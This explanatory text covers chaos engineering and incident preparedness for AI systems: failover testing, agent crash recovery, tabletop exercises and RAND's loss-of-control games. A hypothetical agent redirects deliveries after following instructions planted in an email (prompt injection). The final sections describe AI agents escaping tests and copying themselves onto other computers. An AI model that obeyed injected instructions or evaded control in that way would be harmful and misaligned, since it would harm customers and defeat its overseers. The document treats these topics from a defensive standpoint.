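The method became widely known through Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey program switches off the company's own servers at random. Netflix (2011) compared this to practising with a spare tyre. A driver may not know whether the spare has any air in it, or remember how to fit it. Puncturing a tyre in the driveway every Sunday would test both, but it would be expensive, whereas a company that rents its servers can replace one automatically at almost no cost. Chaos Monkey runs in working hours, with engineers standing by, so that the same failure at 3 a.m. on a Sunday causes no trouble.

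### How Netflix runs an experiment

Engineers begin by choosing a number that indicates whether the service is working normally. Netflix counts how many videos customers start each second. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam et al., 2017) reports that this number varies slowly and predictably over the day, so engineers can tell when something is wrong. Processor load would be a poorer choice because it can change without any customer noticing.

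The engineers then predict what a failure will do. One Netflix service stores the point where each customer stopped watching a film. If it fails, the film should still play, but from the beginning, so customers who lose the service should start as many videos as everyone else.

To limit the damage, the engineers break the service for only a few people. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that picks 1% of users at random and makes all their requests to the bookmark service fail. Another random 1% keep the service and act as a control group.

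The system stopped the test early if customers in the test group had too much trouble. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data was about five minutes old, so the engineers used a separate feed that lagged by only seconds. They ran tests between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, and tests running at the same time could together affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region.

Afterwards, engineers repair what failed and run the test again. They also repeat tests that went well, because Netflix changes its software or settings hundreds of times a day, and any change could break a fallback. In 2017 the company held monthly rehearsals for losing a whole region. It couldn't switch off Amazon's data centres, so it redirected customers as if the region had failed.

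### What the tests found that plans had missed

Google's engineers started a similar programme, DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. DiRT tests people and paperwork as well as computers. Google's *Weathering the Unexpected* describes one exercise in which the testers imagined an earthquake near the company's headquarters and took down a real data centre. Some teams tried to move their services onto their office computers, but the testers had disconnected those too, because an earthquake would have cut off the offices. Losing the data centre also broke the login system, which locked most teams out of their machines. With no work to do, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafés.

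Several plans failed in ways that would have been hard to spot by reading them. The internal approval-tracking system switched to its backup correctly, but all the approvers were in the disconnected offices, and only they could name substitutes. In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right phone call. In the next exercise, more than 100 people found the plan, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40.

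Netflix's tests revealed time limits that engineers had set wrongly, and services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. In one test, engineers made a service about 900 milliseconds slower. The program that relied on it kept waiting for replies until it had no room for new work, and it temporarily stopped calling the service. A slow service can therefore do as much damage as a missing one. The engineers also found mismatched time limits without running an experiment, by collecting settings from across the company in one place.

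All of this comes from the companies' own accounts, and neither company measured how many outages its tests had prevented. Google acknowledges that DiRT has caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. The exercises also did not anticipate everything. Google's Kripa Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy had "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

Netflix also found that a service can pass a test and then fail in a different way. In one experiment, the rest of the system coped well when a service returned errors, but in a real incident the service's servers vanished from the directory that other programs use to find them, a failure the testing tool could not imitate. An AI model can also return an error, slow down or disappear from a supplier's list, and engineers should test each failure separately.

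### Withdrawing a model in three stages

Suppose an insurer's chat assistant uses a model, M, to answer 100 messages a second. If M is unavailable, the software sends messages to a backup model from another supplier. The engineers plan to withdraw M from 1% of customers for an hour, then from 5%, then from a whole region. That region sends 30 messages a second and the backup there can answer 40, so it should have enough capacity.

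Normally 98% of messages get an answer within ten seconds. The engineers predict this will stay the same without M. They compare customers who lose M with an equally large control group or, in the regional test, with customers in other regions. The software counts late or missing answers among the latest 600 messages in each group. If the test group has 18 more than the control group, a gap of three percentage points, the software restores M. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. The software also restores M if the assistant pays any claim twice, and anyone on the team can stop the test by hand.

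| Stage | Messages moved per second | Time to reach 600 messages | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of customers | 1 | 10 minutes | The access key for the backup has expired |
| 5% of customers | 5 | 2 minutes | The backup cannot read photographs of handwritten forms |
| One region | 30 | 20 seconds | The backup is overloaded |

In the 1% test, every message fails because of the expired key, and the software restores M within half a minute. The engineers renew the key and run the test again, this time for the full hour.

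The problem with photographs is easier to miss, because only one message in 5,000 contains a photograph of a handwritten form. An hour at 1% covers 3,600 messages and has about a 51% chance of including at least one. An hour at 5% covers 18,000 and has a 97% chance. Even then, a few failures won't noticeably change the average, so somebody has to read the failed messages. Netflix had the same difficulty with rare brands of television, because the total number of videos started would hardly change if one brand could not play videos at all.

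The hidden fault in the regional test involves a second program, which reads documents that customers send in. It also uses M, and its owners chose the same backup. In the smaller tests, the engineers withdrew M only from the chat assistant, so they never saw both programs switch to the backup at once. The document reader adds 15 requests a second, bringing the total to 45, but the backup can handle only 40.

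The queue grows by five requests a second. After 80 seconds, 400 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait ten seconds. The insurer's software times out after ten seconds and sends the request again, but the original stays in the queue. The backup is soon processing requests that have already timed out, while the repeated ones join the end of an even longer queue, so from then on almost every answer comes too late.

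The software detects the problem about 91 seconds into the test and restores M. By then, about 330 customer messages have entered the ten-second queue. If the monitoring data had been five minutes old, the number would have been more than 9,000. The engineers can fix the fault by letting documents wait until M returns, since no customer is waiting at a screen for them, and by limiting how often the software retries. Then they repeat the regional test.

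### Why results at 1% do not scale up

No extra messages were late when the repaired backup served 1% or 5% of customers. Extrapolating from those results in a straight line would give the wrong prediction for the regional test, because a backup that is slightly too small behaves quite differently from one just large enough. In the regional test, the backup could handle eight ninths of the requests, and repeated attempts turned that modest shortage into an almost complete failure.

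Engineers call this a retry storm, and it can continue after its cause has gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a service that normally receives 300 requests a second. Once it slows down, customers' programs repeat their requests and the load rises to 560 a second, which keeps the service slow. The same paper summarises a study of 22 such self-sustaining failures at 11 organisations. More than half of the failures involved repeated requests. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue had not emptied 600 seconds after the load fell.

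Limiting retries of failed requests can help when several parts of a system fail together. In simulations of such failures for *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026), standard retry rules cut success rates by a quarter. Rules that allowed fewer retries as the system became busier avoided the loss.

AI companies have had similar trouble with backups. On 19 July 2026, ChatGPT lost one copy of a regional database during maintenance. The region's remaining capacity couldn't carry the full load, and the automatic system moved too little traffic elsewhere, according to OpenAI (2026). Engineers had to redirect traffic by hand, and the disruption lasted about an hour. OpenAI said it would explicitly check that its services could survive the loss of a database copy.

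A fallback can also make the problem worse. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that normally gets its data through an intermediate service and goes straight to the source when that service fails. In this example, the service failed because the source was overloaded, so the fallback adds to the overload. An insurer could likewise add to an overload by sending all its traffic to another model on the same overloaded cloud.

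Even a successful regional test can't reproduce the rush to a shared replacement that might follow if M's supplier withdrew it everywhere, because every other company keeps using M during the test. When ChatGPT failed in June 2024, the AI search service Perplexity ran out of capacity. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) attributed this to a surge in requests, but nobody has established how many came from ChatGPT's users. Several suppliers can also fail at once for unrelated reasons. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all disrupted for the same 93 minutes on 3 September 2026, according to Ticong's calculation in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026), and no supplier linked the incidents.

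The insurer can't ask its competitors to join a test, but it can simulate their demand by limiting its backup to, say, half the usual capacity. It can also pay the supplier to reserve capacity for it, because a promise of 40 requests a second is worth little if the supplier has promised the same to every customer and expects only a few to need it.

Engineers should also keep measuring after M is back, or they would miss a second failure during the recovery. On 23 July, OpenAI's services had begun to recover from a network failure when an infrastructure provider's automatic protection against attacks disrupted them again. According to OpenAI (2026), full recovery took another three hours.

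### A backup that answers fluently but worse

When Netflix can't produce personal recommendations, it shows a list of popular films, which may be dull but isn't wrong. A substitute language model can produce a fluent but false answer, for example that a customer's policy covers flood damage, and the software will still record a quick and successful reply.

If M answers 95% of questions correctly and the backup answers 90%, switching to the backup doubles the number of wrong answers but doesn't change response times or error messages. By the same calculation as for the colonoscopies, the insurer would have to mark about 431 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two minutes an answer, that takes about 29 hours, which is far too slow to stop a one-hour test. The insurer could watch for customers who rephrase a question or ask for a human, but this would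 miss customers who believe a wrong answer. It would be better to slip in questions with known answers, as in a drill for staff, because a program can mark them within seconds. These questions will be simpler than some real ones, so staff should still mark a sample of the real answers afterwards.

Without such checks, a poor fallback can stay in place for a long time. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* warns that a bad fallback may take years to cause visible trouble.

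### Half-finished tasks and lost memory

An AI agent can change records and send payments as well as answer questions. Suppose an agent instructs the payments system to pay a claim, and the agent's software crashes before the confirmation arrives. If the software retries the payment after restarting, the customer may get the money twice. If it treats the payment as complete, the customer may get nothing.

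Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied this problem by interrupting agent software at chosen moments, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. The safest version gave each action a unique number so that the receiving system could ignore repeats. It also kept a ledger of the actions it had started, and after a crash it queried the receiving system to find out what had happened. In 200 trials on each platform that involved a crash or a repeated request, this version never carried out an action twice. Each of the three simpler versions did so 117 times.

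When Xu removed the check that runs after a crash, duplicate prevention still kept any action from happening twice. But in all 100 trials where the software crashed just after acting, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. In a real shutdown, staff would have to look up each of those cases by hand.

The version with all the safeguards handled about one seventh as many actions in a given time as the least protected one. It also did not mark an action as finished without a record of it, so when Xu made the recording fail, 75 of 100 actions on each platform stayed unresolved. Xu used recorded model responses, and the slowdown would probably matter less if the software were already waiting several seconds for a live model. The results come from one piece of software acting on a small test database, so other systems may do better or worse.

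An insurer should therefore withdraw M during tasks as well as between them. It should count payments in the payments system, as Xu did with a separate record at the receiving end, because the agent's own log may be missing the actions that went wrong.

A conversation may also be half-finished when the backup takes over. If M's supplier stores the earlier messages, the backup may start without them, and a customer who has already described a burst pipe will have to begin again. If the insurer sends the backup the whole conversation instead, each request becomes longer and the backup may handle fewer of them. Tools for testing this are still immature. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) introduced a tool that can disrupt messages between agents, calls to models and calls to tools, and that keeps matching records of runs with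 and without the fault. It did not yet include memory faults.

### Agents that pass on errors

When several agents share a job, each agent builds on the mistakes of the one before it. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks while dropping, delaying or damaging the messages between them. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. The researchers chose where to place the faults, so this rate does not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

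Of the failures, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message was missing, the share rose to 76.2%. Suppose one agent summarises an insurance policy, a second decides a claim for flood damage, and a third checks the decision. If the summary loses the line that excludes flood damage, it still looks complete. The third agent approves the payment because nothing it has received contradicts the decision.

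How the agents were connected mattered far more than which model they used. Despite the faults, agents completed 53.0% of tasks in a "flat" arrangement, where they often had another route to the same information, but about 3% when they worked in sequence or in a hierarchy. Switching to the flat arrangement fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failed tasks, whereas switching models fixed between 0.2% and 4.5%. The insurer might therefore gain more by letting its checking agent read the original policy than by buying a better backup model. That works only if the same fault doesn't block access to the policy. Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when faults affected every route to the evidence.

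*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Groups of agents built on language models were more reliable than groups of traditional software agents when some members were faulty. The two results are compatible, since an agent can detect a faulty agent more easily if it also receives messages from working ones.

Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily help an agent recover from tool faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents jobs such as booking travel and made some of their tools time out, reject requests or return partial answers. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a more elaborate one that reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. With so few faults, the difference could be due to chance, and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old.

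Engineers also have to be careful about what they conclude from such tests. Suppose they tell an agent that a customer has cancelled a policy, when the customer's file says otherwise, and the agent refuses the claim. The agent may have ignored the file or never opened it, and these faults call for different repairs. *SSCBench* (2026), which examined 1,191 runs with injected faults, requires proof that the agent could see the correct information before it first used the false information. The insurer's records should therefore include what each agent did and what it had read by then.

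### Testing where a failure could hurt someone

The obvious objection to live testing is that it may harm users who didn't agree to take part. The harm could be much greater for a patient whose scan goes unread than for a customer who waits an extra minute for a chat reply. Even specialists seem hesitant. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found surprisingly little about experiments on live systems, although they are one of the method's main principles.

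One answer is to test a copy of the system. At Google, experts from several departments review unfamiliar tests and agree on how to undo them before the tests are run in an isolated environment. But Google warns that the copy's settings may differ from the real system's. Netflix's engineers couldn't reproduce their whole system. A copy of the insurer's chat assistant would probably have left out the document reader, so testing it wouldn't have revealed the overload.

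Running a test on a small share of cases limits how many people it can harm, but not how badly. If a hospital withdraws a model from 1% of 2,000 scans, 20 patients depend on the fallback. A doctor would have to read those scans promptly, and the hospital would need to restore the model as soon as the doctor fell behind. In a power grid, a 1% test may not even limit the number of people harmed, because generators on the same grid are physically connected and a mistake in one place can affect customers outside the test.

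Organisations can also withdraw a service at a scheduled time. Google found that teams relied too heavily on Chubby, an internal service used by many of its other systems, because they believed it would always be available. Google then planned outages of Chubby, which are mentioned in its *Service Level Objectives*. A scheduled outage exposes careless dependence when engineers are ready to help. A hospital could likewise schedule an outage for a quiet morning and call in extra staff, but it would then learn little about how it would cope on a busy night.

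A hospital may be safer leaving the main model in charge and sending copies of real requests to the backup. Doctors don't see the backup's answers during treatment, and researchers later compare them with the main model's. The hospital can copy every scan, which tests the backup under full load without relying on it for any patient. The insurer could have found its overload this way. The method uses extra computing, and it doesn't test whether the switch to the backup works or what staff do when the main model goes offline. Grid operators can rehearse the switch and the staff response in a simulator, then try them live on equipment they can disconnect safely.

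Some live tests will remain too dangerous. Google excuses a service from a test if its engineers already know the service would fail, but it records the result as a failure and never lets a service pass untested. A hospital should treat its fallbacks the same way. If doctors consider it unsafe to withdraw a model for ten minutes, with the model on standby and extra staff in the room, the hospital should assume that an unplanned withdrawal would be worse and improve the fallback before relying on the model any further.

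## The CISA exercises and the AI incident playbook

Failure injection can show whether a backup works, but somebody still has to decide to switch to it. People can practise that decision in a tabletop exercise, which takes a few hours and puts no patient or customer at risk. In 2024 the US government held its first two such exercises with companies on AI security incidents, and used them to write a playbook. Both were mainly about sharing information, so an organisation that wants to rehearse a shutdown can borrow the format but has to supply much of the content itself.

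### Two exercises in 2024

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect US computer networks and essential services such as power and water. On 13 June 2024 it brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour tabletop exercise. The companies CISA named included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and several AI security companies. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department also took part. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 15 companies took part and that cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

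Participants worked through a simulated security incident involving an AI system. CISA wanted to learn what companies and agencies would tell one another, how companies would respond as the incident developed, and where their plans needed work. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that companies new to this kind of cooperation first had to agree on a vocabulary with companies CISA already knew.

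CISA named no hospital or water company among the participants, so perhaps none of them represented the people who would lose a service in a shutdown. The second exercise, which Scale AI hosted later that year, came closer to representing those people. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, it tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their work.

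Very little of what happened in the exercises is public. CISA posted the scenario for the first, which has three modules, each with injects, discussion questions and intended outcomes. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) encouraged water companies to consider reusing it. But CISA does not appear to have published the second scenario, or any account of what participants decided in either exercise. Outsiders therefore don't know whether anyone proposed switching the AI system off or, if so, how long the others took to agree.

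There are good reasons for some secrecy, since companies speak more freely in private and a list of their weaknesses would help attackers. CISA could still have published totals, such as how many of the 15 companies could name the person with authority to stop a model. Even a full transcript would contain little about any one company, though, because if 50 people share four hours equally, each speaks for less than five minutes.

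### What became of the playbook

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. According to CISA, it covers how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency may do with the reports. The playbook is useful to a company that discovers an attack on a model other companies also use, but a manager deciding whether to switch off an agent needs a different document.

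Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised regular updates to the playbook, but the agency appears not to have published a revised edition by December 2026. In September 2025, eight months after the playbook's publication, CISA's web page on the exercises still described it as something the agency would write.

By then the unit that ran the exercises had lost most of its support staff. A contract expired on 25 July 2025, and the number of contractors from that firm fell from more than 100 to 10, one person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. These contractors had written memos and arranged meetings, which is much of the work of revising a playbook or holding a third exercise. An employee told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that cuts had "significantly reduced" the agency's capacity to deliver technical services. The cuts are a plausible reason for the lack of updates, although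 CISA has not explained it.

In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency had also had little visible part in the new task force. But it is still working on AI security. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes guidance from CISA and its foreign counterparts on defending against attacks that AI agents help carry out.

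In autumn 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a framework for responding to AI incidents. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026) recommends the framework but notes that few organisations have updated their playbooks for AI.

### AI exercises in 2025 and 2026

Apart from exercises on loss of control, the larger publicly known ones treated AI mostly as a weapon or a political problem. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives played through a crisis over Taiwan, with China using AI to help attack American infrastructure. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, such as a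 cyberattack that cuts off banking, power or water. OpenAI confirmed to Curi that it holds preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reports that the companies' planning focuses mainly on educating Congress.

*Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) describes an ISACA survey of more than 1,800 security professionals, conducted for a report published in September 2026. In the survey, 64% said their organisation had never held an exercise on an AI incident, and only 8% said it held them regularly. 48% had no AI playbook or did not know whether they had one. The exercises covered subjects such as leaks of sensitive data, fraud committed with AI, and misuse by employees. A firm could rehearse all of these without considering who would be harmed if it had to switch off its own AI system.

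### How to build a tabletop exercise

The organisers should begin with a decision they want to test, such as whether the weekend manager will stop the agent without waiting for the director. A broad question like "Are we ready for an AI incident?" gives participants nothing to decide. Once the organisers have chosen a decision, they also know whom to invite. In this example, they need the weekend manager, the engineer who would carry out the order, and whoever answers the phone when customers complain.

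They then write a scenario in which sensible people could disagree, and a few injects that each make the previous answer harder to defend. A facilitator reads out the injects and keeps time, and someone else takes notes, because a facilitator who is also writing will miss things.

The 60-minute role-play from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, is a good example of a small exercise. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes one scenario, in which a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes (convincing fake videos made with AI) while people are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences.

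The tool in this scenario still runs, and nobody has broken into anything. If it too often labels genuine videos of dark-skinned people as fake, the team could discard its verdict and ask analysts to judge by eye, but the analysts may do worse than the biased tool. Participants therefore have to compare the tool with its fallback, which they could avoid if the scenario involved a hacker and everyone agreed to shut the tool down. In a group of six, each participant also gets ten minutes. CISA's format is better for finding out which organisations would call each other, and In-Q-Tel's is better for finding out what one team would do.

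The note-taker should record the time of each decision and the assumptions behind it. The assumptions matter most because the exercise does not test them. If the head of customer service says her team can ring every hospital within an hour, the group should review that claim the same day and assign someone to test it with the real phone list by a set date. Each repair needs an owner, a deadline and a check, unlike an entry such as "improve communication with hospitals", which has none of them.

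### A one-hour exercise on stopping an agent

Suppose a medical wholesaler has an AI agent that reads customers' orders, checks the stock and books deliveries, handling 50 orders an hour. The exercise tests whether staff can stop the agent while the operations director is away, and whether they will think about who relies on it. The director attends but may not speak until the end.

| Minutes into the exercise | Time in the story | Inject | Decision |
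|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2:00 p.m. | A clinic's order has gone to an address it has never heard of. The agent changed the address after reading an email. | Is this an incident, and who is in charge of it? |
| 15 | 2:30 p.m. | An engineer finds that 12 of the last 600 orders went astray in the same way. The director, who normally approves shutdowns, is on a plane. | Who may stop the agent, and does all of it have to stop? |
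| 30 | 3:00 p.m. | The control panel shows that the agent has stopped. Two customers have just received new confirmations from it. | How can anyone tell whether it is off? |
| 45 | 3:45 p.m. | A hospital pharmacist rings. The hospital's stock system orders dialysis fluid from the agent automatically and has had no reply. The fluid will run out tonight, and the last van leaves at 5 p.m. | Should the agent go back on, and if not, how will the hospital get its fluid? |

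If the group has not stopped the agent by the third inject, the facilitator announces that the chief executive has ordered it stopped, so that the exercise can continue. Someone may ask early on which customers depend on the agent. The facilitator should answer that the company has a list of customers but no record of which ones order automatically. If the group then starts ringing hospitals, it has found the problem half an hour early, and the facilitator should let it benefit from that. The last call can come from a small dialysis clinic that nobody thought to ring.

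Restarting a compromised agent to save one delivery would be a poor answer when a person can take the order by phone and load the van. But a group that is satisfied with that solution has missed that other hospitals may be in the same position and not have noticed yet. Staff should search the records for customers whose orders arrive at fixed times or in an identical format, and phone those buying urgent supplies first.

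The facilitator can make the exercise more realistic without touching a live system. When the engineer says she can cut off the agent's access in five minutes, the facilitator can ask which account the agent uses and who else can change it. If she has to look this up, the note-taker has found a gap to fix.

### Where AI incidents differ from ordinary cyber incidents

The wholesaler probably has a ransomware plan already, and much of it will still be useful, because staff would need to preserve records, cut off access and tell customers. But the plan may assume that somebody has broken in. According to Brennen, In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents found that 95% involved no attacker. The true share today could be lower, because the incidents happened between 1988 and 2021, before AI agents were common, and companies may keep quiet about attacks. Even so, a biased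 deepfake detector wouldn't trigger a plan that begins when the security team detects an intruder.

It might also miss an attack. The agent redirected the wholesaler's deliveries because it followed instructions in an email (an attack called prompt injection), so nobody had to steal a password or install malicious software. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Playbook Breaks* that such an attack can look like an ordinary successful request in network monitoring.

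Investigators then have trouble reproducing the attack, since the same email may fool a model once and fail the next time. If it works one time in ten, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of never seeing it work and wrongly clearing the agent. She would need 29 tries to bring that chance below 5%. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore advise investigators to reconstruct what happened from records instead of relying on rerunning the attack. They add that another AI model asked to examine the malicious email may refuse because of its own safeguards.

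Repairs are also less certain. A software company can often fix a vulnerability with a patch, whereas a new instruction telling the agent to ignore address changes in emails might make it ignore a real address change from a clinic. It may be unclear who should make the repair, too. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four natural owners of an AI incident: the security team, the team that runs the AI platform, the department using the application, and the privacy or legal office.

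### What a shutdown playbook should contain

The playbook should begin with the events that trigger it. For the wholesaler, these might be two misdirected orders in a day, or one instance of the agent following a stranger's instruction. It also needs triggers for failures that involve no attacker, such as an error rate twice the usual level. Staff can notice such a rise only if they know the usual rate, and *AI incident response plans*, from the privacy association IAPP, recommends recording this baseline in advance.

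The playbook should name the role that may stop the agent, plus a deputy for every hour the agent runs, and let them act without asking permission. It should also say that nobody will be punished for a reasonable false alarm. In ISACA's March 2026 poll, 20% of respondents did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. A manager who doesn't know that has an incentive to wait for someone else to act.

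Whether staff should stop the agent or ring the hospitals first depends on how fast the harm is growing. The wholesaler's agent misdirects 2% of its orders, or about one an hour if the attacker sends no more emails. In the 20 minutes staff would spend ringing hospitals, it would misdirect a third of an order on average, so they should ring first. If the agent were sending patients' records to a stranger, they should stop it at once and ring afterwards.

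Staff may not have to stop everything. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend preparing a series of smaller measures for each system, such as removing an agent's access to one tool within minutes. The wholesaler could stop the agent from changing addresses but let it keep booking deliveries to known ones. Because the attack may extend beyond the address changes staff have noticed, a person should check the remaining orders, and the playbook should specify what would trigger a full stop.

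Before anyone changes or deletes anything, an engineer should copy the evidence. Meghnagi and colleagues list prompts, outputs, the agent's tool use, its searches for information, and who was behind each request. The engineer should also save the agent's instructions and note the model version, because a supplier may replace the model before the investigation ends. These records contain personal data, so the company has to decide beforehand who may read them and how long to keep them.

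Everyone who depends on the system needs to know what has stopped, when it stopped and how to get the work done without it, and needs a warning about any bad outputs they may already have received. The contact list should include how long each of them can manage without the system, taken from the dependency map. IAPP's plan puts the review of downstream dependencies after the system has stopped, which would have been too late for the hospital if the hospital had not phoned. The wholesaler should also keep the phone list where the agent cannot access it. If the agent normally sends all emails to customers, stopping it will also stop the notices.

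Staff should confirm that the agent is off by checking the systems it acts on, because the control panel in the exercise may cover only one of two running copies. If engineers cancel the agent's login to the order system, that system will reject any order from a remaining copy, and the rejected attempts will show that the copy is still running. Staff can then watch for an hour to confirm that no new orders appear under the agent's name. This check would miss a copy that runs only once a week, so the login should stay cancelled.

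The conditions for restarting are easiest to agree on before anyone is losing money. The wholesaler might require engineers to block the route the attack used, repeat the malicious email at least 29 times without success, and rerun a standard set of normal orders to check that the repair has not broken anything. Since 29 tries would probably miss a weakness that appears once in a thousand attempts, the agent should return in stages, with a person approving every change of address at first. Staff should also correct the misdirected orders before the agent restarts.

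Brennen warns that finding the cause of an incident can take weeks, and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan, written before deployment, for what to do with the system during that time. A fallback that has to last for weeks is much more demanding. Two people with telephones may be able to replace the wholesaler's agent for an afternoon, but handling 50 orders an hour for three weeks would be hard to staff.

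### Whether such exercises work

There is reasonable evidence that emergency exercises teach participants, but much less that they improve the response to a real emergency. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017), a research review by Skryabina and colleagues, found that exercises tended to improve participants' knowledge of plans and their confidence. Confidence is a weak measure, though. The Turkish pupils, for example, did not notice how little they had learned with a chatbot.

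It is hard to tell whether tabletop exercises improve emergency responses, because real emergencies are rare and organisations that hold exercises may be better prepared in other ways. A company with many branches could get stronger evidence by choosing half of them at random for a tabletop exercise and then, three months later, holding a shutdown drill at all of them. It could compare how long each branch took to stop the system and how many of the system's dependants it told. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for AI.

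Two pandemic exercises held shortly before Covid-19 suggest that finding a problem is often easier than fixing it. In October 2016, more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic in Britain. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient for such an emergency and listed 22 detailed lessons. Most had not been fully implemented when Covid-19 arrived, partly because officials had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

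One lesson concerned hospitals' fallback plan to free beds by moving patients into social care. Local organisations doubted that social care could cope. In spring 2020, more than three years after the exercise revealed this dependency, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people into care homes within a month, without routinely testing them for the virus.

After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation that later gave them a starting point for the Coronavirus Act. But even a government that had acted on all 22 lessons would have been prepared mainly for flu, and would still have had to work out how to test and trace on a huge scale for a different virus. An AI exercise also prepares people mainly for the scenario it rehearses, so a wholesaler that has rehearsed a hijacked agent may not be ready for a supplier that withdraws its model overnight.

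The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise with other federal agencies and 12 states from January to August 2019. The scenario was a flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise revealed three problems that returned in 2020: participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, states were confused about how to request supplies, and the country could not make enough protective equipment.

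It would be unfair to blame the government for failing to repair everything, because the first American Covid-19 case came only five months after the final part of the exercise. That was too little time to build a mask industry, but officials could have settled who was in charge, at almost no cost. An organisation should therefore sort its repairs by how long they take and finish the quick ones within days. The wholesaler can name a deputy for its director the same afternoon, even if a proper record of automatic orders takes until summer.

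An exercise can also do harm if the gaps it reveals go unrepaired, because managers may believe that holding it has prepared them. The board should ask how many repairs staff have finished and checked, rather than how many exercises the company has held. A good way to check the repairs is to run a second exercise that requires the same decision in a different scenario, as Google found when it repeated its disaster test.

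## Exercises on an AI system that has escaped control

Staff at the medical wholesaler could stop their agent by cancelling its login. But if an AI system had copied itself onto other people's computers, officials might have to switch off those computers, some of which could be running a hospital's records or a city's water pumps. The shutdown would affect many people who had never used the AI. RAND, a US research institute, and the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, have both designed games about this kind of emergency.

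### RAND's report on emergency preparedness

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published in July, examines how governments and companies could prepare for such incidents. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people no longer adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

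The word "adequately" is open to dispute. If an agent copies itself to one server without permission and an engineer deletes the copy an hour later, one company might call this a loss of control and another a bug. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection depends mainly on developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, with few outside checks. Models may behave differently in tests than in real use, and people can modify openly available models with little oversight. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection still lags, even after AI agents broke out of tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026.

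Companies' safety frameworks also differ on when to escalate a problem, and there is no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detectors may not be enough to contain the AI, especially if it has already gained control of significant resources. The later the problem is noticed, the more computers responders may have to switch off, disrupting more of the people who rely on them.

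The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. Governments should track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Developers should write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. The main recommendations do not include listing the services that containment would interrupt.

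That list would matter most in the worst cases. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for responding after control has been lost, and its most severe level allows for the shutdown of critical infrastructure and heavy collateral damage. Officials would need some idea of how much damage to expect before they could sensibly choose that level.

### Four rehearsals of a robot insurgency

RAND's *Infinite Potential* series puts players in charge of the response to an AI crisis for two hours. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that it has since held hundreds of such simulations.

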